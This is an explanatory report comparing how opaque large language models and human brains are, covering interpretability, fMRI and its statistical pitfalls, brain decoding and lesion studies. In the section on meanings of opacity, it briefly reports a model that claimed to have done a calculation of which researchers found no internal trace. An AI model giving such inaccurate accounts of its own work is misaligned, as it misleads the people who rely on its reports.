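# Is a large neural network more opaque than the human brain? Interpretability tools and neuroscience methods compared

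## What does it mean to call a brain or a neural network opaque?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one fragment at a time. Its core is an artificial neural network, a very large collection of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of varying strength. An automatic training process sets those strengths, rather than an engineer. The people who build a model therefore do not necessarily know how it arrives at a given sentence, and many of them describe it as opaque, or as a "black box". Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside. Neuroscientists have asked much the same question about the brain for far longer, and people arguing about AI now often compare brains with neural networks.

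A neural network can be easier to study than a brain and still be poorly understood. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, called the lack of understanding of AI systems "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, had earlier written in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that he was struck by "how much easier my job is than a neuroscientist's". Both can be right, because a researcher can collect a great deal of data without knowing what any of it means. Amodei himself grants that data are much easier to collect from artificial networks than from biological ones. Fortune (2025) reported that some AI experts dismiss the problem altogether, arguing that human minds are often inscrutable too and people depend on one another regardless.

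At a university "AI Day" in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience which groups, from computer scientists to employees of the big laboratories, fully understand how modern AI works. He then showed a slide describing AIs as black boxes that no one fully understands. James Henry, who was listening and had prepared a talk on why AI is not a black box, objects in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026) that the slide conflated whether a model can be inspected with whether it is fully understood. Anyone who has a model's files can look inside it, though no one has finished making sense of what is there, and no one fully understands a brain either.

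This report distinguishes *access* to a system from *understanding* of it. Access is how much of the system's internal state and structure an investigator can measure and change. Understanding is being able to explain how the parts produce the behaviour well enough to predict new cases.

### The brain

A neuron is a cell that receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends them out along another fibre, the axon. Its output is a series of spikes, electrical pulses that each last about a millisecond. There is usually a small gap, the synapse, where the axon meets another cell. A spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap and binds to receptor molecules on the other cell, making that cell more or less likely to fire. Other chemicals spread more widely and alter how whole groups of cells respond. A single cell in the cortex, the brain's folded outer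 sheet, receives thousands of synaptic inputs. Experience changes the strength of synapses, which neuroscientists think is a large part of how brains learn.

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, joined by roughly 100 trillion synapses according to Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025). About 16 billion of the neurons are in the cortex, and the brain contains nearly as many other cells as neurons, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The 86 billion figure is uncertain. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that four brains support only an average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same counting technique, gives 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group did that later study, nevertheless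 defended the familiar figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). So neuroscientists still disagree even about how many neurons a brain has.

### The language model

A model's parts are known exactly. Text enters as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, in a design called a transformer. Each layer has two components, *attention* and an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer). Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "bat" can lose its animal associations if "baseball" came earlier. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each component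 takes the current vector as input and adds its result back in, and this running vector is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The MLP's hidden units are the *artificial neurons* of a language model. In the textbook version, a unit multiplies each number in its input by a stored number, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed curve:

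a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The stored numbers w are *weights*, which stay the same for every input once training is over. The result a is the unit's *activation* on this input. Each unit then adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights have been available to download since July 2026, illustrates the scale of a large neural network. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers and uses about 104 billion of those weights on any one token. Its residual stream is 7,168 numbers wide. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes the MLP layers, whose hidden units are grouped into 896 blocks, called experts, of 3,072 units each, plus two more blocks that are always on. That makes about 2.76 million artificial neurons in a layer. For each token the model selects 16 of the 896 experts, so with the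 two blocks that are always on, it uses roughly 55,000 of the layer's neurons.

Engineers write the code that lays out this structure and the code that trains it. Training starts from weights that do nothing useful. The training program shows the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, adjusts the weights to make the real one slightly more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Further training makes the network more likely to follow instructions, give answers that human raters prefer, and work through a problem before answering. Nobody writes a rule for summarising a contract or rhyming a couplet at any stage. Amodei compares the process to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the soil and the trellis but not the position of each leaf. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable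 Bases* compares the weights to a compiled program, the machine-readable version of software without the programmer's names and comments, and the architecture to the machine that runs it. Unlike a compiled program, the weights were never translated from readable source code.

### Two kinds of neuron

In 1943, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that either turns on or does not, and artificial networks descend from that simplification. Researchers can try to measure how much it leaves out by testing how large an artificial network has to be to stand in for one real cell.

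Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, ran the test on simulated cells. They began with the simplest standard model of a neuron, which adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit predicted its spikes almost perfectly, to the millisecond. They then used a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, including its full branching shape and the electrical properties of its membrane. Fully connected networks, deep or wide, failed to imitate this cell, but a network that processes stretches of time succeeded once it had seven layers of 128 channels each. On inputs not used in training, it predicted spikes with a score of 0.991, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and accounted for about 95% of the variation in the cell's voltage.

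Most of the complexity came from one type of receptor, NMDA. The current through an NMDA receptor depends on the local voltage, which neighbouring synapses affect, and it lasts for tens of milliseconds. A branch of dendrite can therefore respond to patterns in where and when inputs arrive, whereas the textbook artificial neuron only takes a weighted sum. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the Hebrew University's brain research centre, equates one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 classical artificial neurons.

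That rate calls for some caution because the target was a simulation, and the result can be no more accurate than the simulation. Finding a seven-layer network also does not prove that a smaller one would fail. And the cell's capacity for complicated responses, as ELSC notes, does not show how much of that capacity a living brain uses. Even with these limits, the result is enough to make any comparison of the two systems by neuron count unreliable.

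Beniaguev and colleagues started from a type of simulation that reproduces nearly all the known electrical behaviour of the neurons it models. Every equation in it is readable, yet they call extracting general principles from such simulations "daunting", so even for a single cell, access to the equations does not guarantee understanding.

### Marr's levels and Humphreys's definition

The vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that a full explanation of an information-processing system has three levels: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what hardware it runs on. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these levels with a cash register. The register computes a sum. It might add decimal digits from the right and carry, or it might work in binary, and its hardware might be gears or silicon. Gears and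 silicon can carry out the same procedure, so knowing one level is not enough to work out the others. Keller and Eisenmann point out that all three levels of a language model seem to be understood, since engineers understand the chips, can write down every matrix multiplication and chose the training objective, yet models do things that nobody predicted from any of this. The multiplications describe how the machine runs whatever weights it holds, but the procedure that matters is how this particular model works out a rhyme or a sum. That procedure lies in the weights, and nobody wrote it. With a brain, researchers have gaps at the hardware level as well.

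The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term *epistemic opacity* for computer simulations, such as climate models, that run through far more steps than anyone can follow. Under the definition he settled on in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Kimi K3 seems to be essentially opaque to humans, since reading its weights at one per second would take nearly 90,000 years. Reading a hundred trillion synapses at that rate would take about three million years. In *Opacity thought through* (2021), Beisbart objects that the definition doesn't specify which elements are relevant. A scientist may well know them all if they are the few large stages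 of the computation, and if they are single additions, it is doubtful that anyone needs to know each one. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition allows for degrees of opacity, which any comparison between a brain and a model requires.

### Four meanings of "opaque"

Difficulty of this sort has several sources, and people who call a system opaque may have any of four in mind.

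A system can be opaque because its inside is closed to measurement, which depends on who is trying to measure it. A customer who sends text to a company's model sees only the text it returns, while an engineer with the weights can read every activation. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) draws this distinction between "shallow opacity", where the people affected do not know what a system does, and the "standard black box" kind, where the analysts do not know either. No one has the engineer's level of access to a living human brain, but a neuroscientist with a consenting patient may have more access to that patient's brain than an outside researcher has to a commercial model whose weights are secret.

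*The inside can be measured but not described briefly.* Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue this using two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and what a strong Go network has learned seems to be spread over a very long list of particulars. They suspect that most human knowledge is similar. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns hold them and that a famous song has red ones, but no principle generates the list. A complete record of such a system would be accurate but nearly useless to a reader. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on the same problem, saying that a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape" with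 turbulence somewhere in it.

The argument applies to both brains and models, and Lillicrap and Kording leave open which is more opaque. They call access to artificial networks "arbitrarily better", but allow that brains may be more modular, closer to linear or noisier, any of which might make a short description easier to find. Grace Lindsay is more hopeful, and argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) that both should have some description more compressed than a list of every weight and activity value, though people may not find it satisfying. Lillicrap and Kording would study how a system learns, because the code for a network that learns to recognise objects fits in under 100 lines, while the trained network has millions of weights. But a learning process can be hard to understand even when its code is short, and *How Complexity Contributes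 to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) treats learning as opaque in its own right, separately from the finished network's predictions.

A system can be called opaque when nobody can predict its behaviour by examining its internals. This is Amodei's main worry. Developers cannot inspect a model's weights and list the harmful things it might do, and they can discover that an odd phrasing defeats its safeguards only by trying it. Anyone with the weights can run the model, but each run shows only how it responds to one input. Whether a brain or a network is more opaque in this sense can depend more on the behaviour being predicted than on the system. Lillicrap and Kording say neuroscientists should be good at modelling the reflex that keeps the eyes steady while the head turns, because the task is simple. That reflex may be easier to predict from its mechanism than a language model's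 answer to a legal question, even though the model is far easier to record.

A system can also be called opaque because it cannot give reasons for what it does. Lenders in some places must be able to explain why they refused a mortgage, and a table of activations would not explain the refusal to the applicant. A language model, like a person, will give an explanation when asked, but the explanation can be wrong. Fortune describes a model that claimed to have done a calculation, though Anthropic's researchers could find no trace of it inside the model. Whether a system can give reasons is also independent of the other senses above. A pocket calculator cannot give reasons, although engineers understand it completely, and neither can a mouse, even if a laboratory records from its brain with many electrodes.

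## What can brain scans show, and what do they miss?

Researchers rarely have a reason to open a healthy person's skull, so most of what they know about activity in the living human brain comes from instruments outside it. Their most common tool for mapping mental functions is functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI. A volunteer performs a task inside a large magnet, and a computer produces a picture of the brain with some regions coloured in. The colours show changes in the blood rather than neurons firing, and inferring neural activity from those changes takes several steps, each of which can go wrong.

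### From neural activity to a coloured map

When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, they use more oxygen, which they take from haemoglobin in the blood. Nearby vessels also widen, and the extra blood usually brings in more oxygen than the neurons use. In classic studies of the sensory cortex, the percentage rise in blood flow was two to four times the percentage rise in oxygen use (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025, *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*). The scanner's signal therefore rises, because there is less oxygen-poor haemoglobin, which weakens the signal by disturbing the magnetic field around it. This is the blood-oxygen-level-dependent signal, or BOLD.

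Blood responds thousands of times more slowly than a neuron fires. After a brief stimulus, the signal may dip very slightly for a second or two. It then peaks about four to five seconds after the stimulus and takes roughly another ten seconds to recover, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*.

The scanner records this signal separately for each *voxel*, a small block of tissue that is the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*, an account from 2004, compares a voxel to a grain of rice and counts about 150,000 of them in a brain. In the simple experiment it describes, the volunteer rests for thirty seconds, does a task for thirty seconds and rests again. For each voxel, the researchers then ask whether the signal went up and down with the task. The usual tool is a general linear model, which in its simplest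 form is

y(t) = βx(t) + c + e(t)

Here y(t) is the voxel's signal at time t, and x(t) is the timetable of the task, delayed and smeared out to match the blood's slow response. The constant c is the baseline and e(t) is noise. Software finds the best-fitting β, divides it by its uncertainty, and colours the voxel if the result passes a threshold.

The colours therefore usually show how strong the statistical evidence for a change is, rather than how active the tissue is. The change itself is small, averaging a 0.37% rise in signal in the regions that responded positively to a calculation task in Epp and colleagues' study. The map also depends on what the researchers compare the task with, so an uncoloured region may have been active in both conditions. In *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, Logothetis (2008) criticises the assumption behind many of these comparisons that one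 can add a single mental step to a task without changing the others. For example, if reading a word aloud also changes how carefully a person looks at it, comparing it with silent reading doesn't isolate the activity due to speech.

### How much activity goes into one data point?

Logothetis examined the 300 most cited cognitive fMRI studies and found an average voxel size of 55 cubic millimetres. He estimates that a voxel of this size contains 5.5 million neurons, 22 to 55 billion synapses, 22 kilometres of dendrites and 220 kilometres of axons. The neuron count looks too high, because his own figure for cortical density, 20,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, gives only 1.1 to 1.65 million neurons per voxel. The 5.5 million figure equals 55 times 100,000, and 100,000 is roughly his count of the neurons beneath each *square* millimetre of cortical surface.

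To estimate how many spikes go into a data point, one also needs a firing rate. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, worked one out from the brain's energy supply. Each spike costs a human cortical neuron about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells run on, and the cortex can afford an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or about one every six seconds. If the scanner samples the voxel every two seconds, then at the low end of the neuron count

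1,100,000 neurons × 0.16 spikes per second × 2 seconds ≈ 350,000 spikes

Logothetis's figure of 5.5 million neurons gives nearly 1.8 million spikes per data point. Newer scans use smaller voxels and sample them more often. Epp and colleagues used 3-millimetre cubes and took a reading every 1.2 seconds, which on the same assumptions gives 100,000 to 150,000 spikes per data point. Lennie's firing rate is an estimate, and extreme values for its inputs raise it to 0.94 spikes per second, which would multiply all these totals by about six. The totals also don't account for the slow response of blood flow, which means each reading still partly reflects what the neurons were doing ten seconds earlier.

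Smaller voxels help up to a point. Whole-brain scans with voxels of one cubic millimetre are possible but still uncommon, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), and each such voxel contains tens of thousands of neurons. The cortex is organised more finely, into layers and columns in which neighbouring cells tend to have similar functions. *Voxel-Matching NORDIC* (2026) cites a working group's figure that resolving these requires voxels about half a millimetre across. At Logothetis's densities, a voxel of that size would still contain around 3,000 neurons.

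Logothetis thinks the main limit on fMRI comes from the brain's own circuitry, so a better scanner would not remove it. Excitatory and inhibitory cells in the cortex are densely interconnected, and both use energy. A region's blood flow can rise because its cells are sending more spikes to other regions or receiving more input, or because excitation and inhibition have increased together with little effect on the output. In monkey experiments that recorded electrical activity and the fMRI signal (BOLD) at the same time, the BOLD response sometimes stayed at full strength when the cells had stopped spiking altogether, as long as the electrical signs of incoming activity remained.

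His best example is a visual area called V5. In monkeys, most V5 neurons respond to movement in a particular direction. To test whether the same is true of people, researchers used an illusion in which a still image seems to drift after a person has watched steady motion in the opposite direction. V5 gave a larger BOLD response during the illusion, which they attributed to direction-selective neurons. But the illusion also attracts attention, which strongly affects BOLD. When a later group gave volunteers a second visual task to keep their attention constant, the difference disappeared. Human V5 may well contain direction-selective neurons, but the first experiment didn't show that it does.

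### When BOLD and oxygen use move in opposite directions

Even the link between BOLD and energy use may be less dependable than textbooks suggest. In a *Nature Neuroscience* study, Epp and colleagues measured both in 40 healthy adults, who completed number series and, as a control task, judged whether the first letter in a row was a vowel. Some also recalled events from their own lives. Alongside ordinary BOLD scans, the researchers measured blood flow, blood volume and magnetic properties of the tissue that depend on oxygen-poor haemoglobin. They then calculated how much oxygen each voxel used by multiplying its blood flow by the oxygen content of arterial blood and by the fraction of that oxygen the tissue takes out.

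In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. When calculation was compared with the control task, this happened in 31% of the voxels where BOLD rose and 66% of those where it fell. In the memory task, the figures were 12% and 54%. These discordant voxels were spread across the cortex and were as common among strong BOLD responses as among weak ones, so discarding the weak responses would not remove them. A replication with ten people, which used matching voxel sizes for BOLD and blood flow, again gave 40%.

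An older equation, the Davis model, explains how this can happen:

BOLD change = M × [1 − F^(α−β) × O^β]

F is blood flow during the task divided by its baseline level, and O is the same ratio for oxygen use. Epp and colleagues took M = 5.5%, α = 0.23 and β = 1.3 from earlier work. Suppose oxygen use rises by 23%. If blood flow rises by 46%, the usual two-to-one ratio, the BOLD signal rises by about 0.7%. If flow rises by only 5%, the signal falls by 1.3%, and anyone looking at the BOLD map would conclude the region had become less active. In the discordant voxels, the tissue seems to meet much of its extra demand by taking more oxygen out of each millilitre of blood.

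Goltermann, Huth and Büchel (2026), in *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, reanalysed the results and attribute most of the effect to noise. The original study had classified each voxel by the sign of its median change across participants. Oxygen use is much harder to measure than BOLD, and where the true change is close to zero, noise largely determines the sign of the estimate. Goltermann and colleagues conclude that where BOLD rises, oxygen use mostly rises too. The journal *eLife* called their case convincing. One of the paper's reviewers was less satisfied and pointed to the many voxels, 77.2% in one analysis, where the change in oxygen use was not statistically significant. Some of those voxels might have a BOLD response with no change in oxygen use, and the data cannot distinguish that from a change too small to detect.

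The reanalysis weakens the 40% figure, which now looks more like an upper estimate.

On average, a rise in BOLD went with a rise in oxygen use even in Epp and colleagues' data. *High-temporal resolution functional PET/MRI reveals coupling between human metabolic and hemodynamic brain response* also found that BOLD and glucose use were linked over time during a task, with a closer link in people who did a working-memory task faster. A fall in BOLD is harder to interpret. *Task-evoked deactivations* found that glucose use rose during a demanding task in some regions where BOLD stayed flat or fell.

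Electrical and magnetic recordings do not rely on signals from the blood. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the tiny voltages that currents in the brain produce on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields from the same currents. Both follow brain activity millisecond by millisecond, but one neuron's signal is far too weak to detect, and a usable signal takes tens of thousands of similarly aligned cells acting together. Both methods locate activity poorly because many different arrangements of currents inside the head would produce the same readings outside it. Researchers have to choose between these arrangements by making assumptions, for example that there are only a few sources. The skull blurs voltages more than magnetic fields, so MEG usually locates activity more accurately, though it has trouble with deep sources and with currents that point straight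 out towards the scalp.

### How reliable are the results?

A brain map with 150,000 voxels involves 150,000 statistical tests. With a threshold that lets through one false result in a thousand, about 150 voxels would appear active by chance. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) recounts how one team found "activation" in a dead salmon this way. Researchers have long corrected for these false positives, often by counting only clusters of neighbouring voxels too large to be explained by chance.

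Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested whether the correction worked. They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest, drew random groups from them and analysed the groups as though the people had been doing a task. Any "activation" was therefore false. They ran nearly three million group analyses with three popular software packages. At most 5% should have produced a false cluster, but the rate reached 70% for some settings. The packages relied on a mathematical description of how noise in neighbouring voxels is related, and real noise did not fit it. A stricter threshold for individual voxels made the problem much smaller, and a method that estimates chance results by reshuffling the data mostly stayed near 5%.

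The paper at first said that the findings cast doubt on some 40,000 studies. The authors corrected that sentence, and Nichols later estimated that about 3,500 studies had the most serious version of the problem. Cox and colleagues, who maintain one of the three packages, replied in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (2017) that the 70% was the single worst result among thousands of cases. They accepted that the assumption about noise was wrong and that some inflation was real. The problem was therefore serious for studies with lax thresholds, but it is no reason to dismiss fMRI as a whole.

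Even with correct software, researchers have many choices to make, such as how much to smooth the images and how to handle head movement. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020), 70 teams analyzed the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two used the same procedure. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result, and for each of three others about 6% did. For each of the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did, so whether a paper reported an effect would have depended a good deal on which team wrote it.

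The teams' underlying maps were often more alike than their conclusions. Taylor and colleagues argued in *Highlight results, don't hide them* (2023) that much of the disagreement came from the threshold, which turns a small difference between two maps into opposite answers. They recommend showing the weaker results faintly instead of removing them. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues had already found significant agreement on active regions when they pooled the maps.

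Sample size matters most when researchers compare one person's brain with another's, for example to link brain connections to intelligence or mental illness. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) examined such links in about 50,000 people. The median correlation was 0.01, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation, and the largest that replicated was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the differences between people. The typical neuroimaging study had about 25 participants. In a sample that small, chance alone can move a correlation by as much as 0.5 in either direction, so two teams can easily reach opposite conclusions.

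Spisak, Bingel and Wager replied in 2023 that methods combining many brain measurements can give repeatable results with a few hundred people, and sometimes fewer. Marek's group agreed that this holds for the strongest effects, such as those for cognitive ability, but maintained that most other effects still require thousands of people. Experiments that compare the same person's brain in two conditions generally don't need such large samples, because the effects are much larger and researchers can scan one volunteer for many hours.

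### Reverse inference

Researchers often want to infer what a person was thinking or feeling from which brain regions became more active. This is called *reverse inference*, and it is weak even when the activity map is sound, because most regions take part in many different activities. Knowing that fear activates a region, for example, does not establish that a person is afraid whenever that region is active.

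Russell Poldrack put numbers on the problem in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). His example was Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe well known for its part in language. In a database of published experiments, it was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language, or 19%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a task involved language, given activity in the area:

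P(language | active) = 0.19 × p / [0.19 × p + 0.085 × (1 − p)]

where p is the probability before looking at the scan. If p is 50%, the scan raises it to 69%. If p is 10%, the scan raises it to only 20%. And this is one of the better-known links between a region and a function.

A *New York Times* opinion article in 2011 claimed that people literally love their iPhones, because the sound and sight of one activated the insula, a region the writer associated with love. Poldrack and more than forty colleagues wrote to the newspaper that as many as a third of all brain imaging studies find activity in the insula. Florian Hutzler's *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se* (2014) defends a more careful use of the method. If researchers already know what task a person is doing, only a few mental processes are plausible, and activity in a region may distinguish between them quite well. Poldrack's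 formula allows for this, since a well-chosen task changes both p and the two percentages. Inferring a mental state from a brain map is less reliable when no known task narrows the possibilities.

### Locating functions and reading patterns

Scans are much better at showing where in the brain a type of processing takes place. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun reported in 1997 that in 12 of the 15 people they tested, a patch on the underside of the brain responded more to faces than to common objects. To test other explanations, they compared faces with scrambled faces, houses and hands. The patch still responded more to faces, so it was unlikely to be responding to some simple visual detail or to body parts in general. Researchers can use the same approach to settle questions that would otherwise be guesswork, such as whether reading computer code depends on the brain's language regions. *Program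 Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers* (2023) reports that it mostly does not.

Locating functions has also helped patients. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman who seemed to be in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis, and then to imagine walking through her home. The two requests activated different regions, the same ones as in healthy volunteers. In a larger study by Bodien and colleagues (2024), 60 of 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands did respond on fMRI or EEG. Owen's study relied on a safer kind of reverse inference, because his team chose two tasks with very different patterns of brain activity and told the patient when to do each, which left few other explanations for a match.

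A region's average response can hide information carried by differences between its voxels. In *multi-voxel pattern analysis*, researchers examine which voxels respond relatively strongly and which respond relatively weakly. Haxby and colleagues (2001) showed six people pictures from eight categories, including faces, cats, houses, chairs and shoes. They split each person's scans in half and compared the patterns. In 96% of comparisons, a category's pattern in one half was more similar to its own pattern in the other half than to another category's. Even voxels that responded most strongly to something else carried information about chairs.

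A voxel pattern is still a pattern of local averages. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* (2016) gives an example from the first visual area of the cortex. Two bars at the same place but at different angles excite different neurons, which lie so close together that one voxel contains both groups. The voxel patterns for the two bars are therefore nearly identical. In the worst case, the pairs of images that look most alike in the scan are those that the neurons separate most sharply. Logothetis also warns that finding two distinguishable patterns does not prove that there are two kinds of neuron.

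### Decoding words and scenes

Language models have helped researchers come closer to reading minds with fMRI than Logothetis suggested in 2008, when he wrote that it "is not and will never be a mind reader". In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, Tang, LeBel, Jain and Huth (2023) scanned three people for 16 hours each while they listened to stories. At a normal speaking rate, more than twenty words can affect a single brain image, so a decoder cannot recover each word directly. The researchers built a model for each person that predicts the BOLD response to any stretch of words. To decode a new story, they used a language model to generate several possible continuations of the text, predicted the person's response to each, and kept the candidates that best matched the scan.

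The decoder's output is a paraphrase. When one participant heard a speaker say that she did not have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about someone who had not even started learning to drive. By one measure of meaning, the decoded text matched the story better than chance at 72% to 82% of time points. The decoder also recovered some of the content of stories that people imagined telling and silent films that they watched. It often got pronouns and names wrong. The fluency of the decoded text is not evidence of accuracy, because the language model would produce fluent sentences whatever the scan contained.

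The decoder also needs a cooperative subject. A decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance, and participants could defeat even one trained on their own scans by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. In *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2025), Tang and Huth reduced the training required by adapting an existing decoder to a new person with about an hour of scans, which could be recorded while the person watched silent films. That person still has to cooperate by lying motionless and paying attention.

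In *Mind captioning* (2025), Tomoyasu Horikawa used brain scans to generate written descriptions of video clips people had watched. Six people watched more than 2,000 short clips, and he trained a linear decoder on each person's scans to predict the numbers a language model uses to represent a written caption of the clip. For a new clip, a second language model started with meaningless text and repeatedly changed words, keeping the changes that brought the text closer to the decoded numbers. The resulting description identified the right clip among 100 candidates about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. When people recalled a clip from memory, accuracy reached nearly 40% for the best participant. The method still worked when Horikawa excluded the brain's language regions, so it was probably not picking up sentences people were saying to themselves.

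MEG allows faster decoding. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), Lévy and colleagues at Meta recorded brain activity in 35 volunteers as they typed sentences they had just memorised. With MEG, their system got 32% of characters wrong on average, and 19% for the best participants, compared with an average of 67% with EEG. The volunteers were moving their fingers, so much of the useful signal probably came from the control of movement, and the result does not show that the system could decode a sentence someone merely thought.

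All these decoders learn a statistical link between brain signals and words, which does not require knowing how neurons turn a scene into a memory or a thought into a sentence. The brain may not even use the information the decoders pick up. Researchers have to interfere with a region to find out what it contributes.

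## What do lesions, stimulation and recordings from single cells establish?

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes of Henry Molaison, a young man with severe epilepsy, to try to relieve his seizures. The tissue included much of the hippocampus. Molaison, whom researchers knew as H.M. until he died in 2008, had fewer seizures afterwards, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new events. He could follow a conversation or repeat a string of digits, but he forgot them within minutes once something distracted him. When the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, he improved over three days of practice, though he never remembered having tried it before.

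Molaison's case suggested that people cannot form lasting memories of events without the hippocampus, whereas a scan might have shown only that it is active while they learn. Researchers can also interfere with a brain briefly, using drugs, light, magnets or electric current, and record the spikes of individual cells with electrodes placed beside them. These methods give closer access than a scanner does, though mostly in animals, and it is easy to draw the wrong conclusions about function from their results.

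### What a deficit implies

A lesion is an area of damaged tissue. If damage to a region reliably takes away an ability, the ability probably depends on that region. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the method's advantage over fMRI, which finds regions that are involved in a task but may not be necessary for it. Lesion and stimulation studies nevertheless declined once scanners allowed researchers to map healthy brains (Siddiqi, Kording and Parvizi, 2022, *Causal mapping of human brain function*).

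Neuropsychologists call opposite patterns of loss in two patients a *double dissociation*, and treat it as much better evidence that two abilities rely on partly separate machinery than a single deficit would be. Molaison's loss alone might mean only that remembering events for days is harder than repeating digits, so that any serious brain damage would affect it first. But in 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described a patient, K.F., with the opposite problem. After an injury to the left side of his brain, K.F. could reliably repeat only one or two digits, yet his long-term learning was normal. If long-term memory were just the harder task, he should have failed at that too.

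Inferences from lesions can still be wrong. David Plaut showed in 1995 that damage to an artificial network trained to read could produce a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words, even though no part of the network specialised in either. Lesion experiments on a microprocessor have been misleading in a similar way. A deficit also does not reveal what the missing tissue did. Scoville had also removed Molaison's amygdala and some of the surrounding cortex, and a later examination of the brain found that a good part of the hippocampus had survived. Researchers needed animal experiments with smaller, more deliberate lesions to begin separating the contributions of these structures.

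### Strokes follow blood vessels

Few patients have had an operation like Molaison's, so most human lesion studies rely on strokes. Researchers outline each patient's damage on a scan, then compare patients with and without damage at each voxel to find where damage is associated with a deficit. A blocked artery kills the tissue it supplies, so the same neighbouring areas tend to die together, which makes it hard to tell which area's loss caused the deficit.

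Suppose an ability depends on region A but not on region B, and losing any tenth of A is enough to abolish the ability. The same artery supplies both regions. Ten patients have each lost a different tenth of A and all of B. Each voxel in A is then intact in nine of the ten patients, while every voxel in B is destroyed in all ten. The standard analysis therefore wrongly identifies B as the region the ability depends on.

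Mah, Husain, Rees and Nachev showed in 2014 that this happens with real strokes. They took scans of 581 patients and simulated deficits by choosing which part of the brain an imaginary ability depended on and working out which patients would have lost it. The standard method put the ability in the wrong place, and the errors followed the layout of the arteries. Adding patients would not remove these errors, because new strokes would follow the same arteries. Mah and colleagues recommended methods that consider the whole pattern of damage at once, but these also require choices about the analysis. *Methodological choices strongly modulate the sensitivity and specificity of lesion-symptom mapping analyses*, a simulation study using scans from 959 stroke survivors, addresses the problem that lesion maps can vary substantially with the analysis settings.

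Brain damage can also affect tissue that it doesn't destroy. Some people ignore everything on one side of space after a stroke deep in the brain. Doctors usually associate this condition, called neglect, with damage to the cortex. *Spatial neglect after subcortical stroke may reflect cortico-cortical disconnection* suggests that the deep damage disrupts communication between areas of cortex that the stroke didn't reach. A map of the dead tissue would miss those areas. Lesion network mapping, the subject of a heated dispute in 2026, is one way to look for them.

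### The dispute over lesion network mapping

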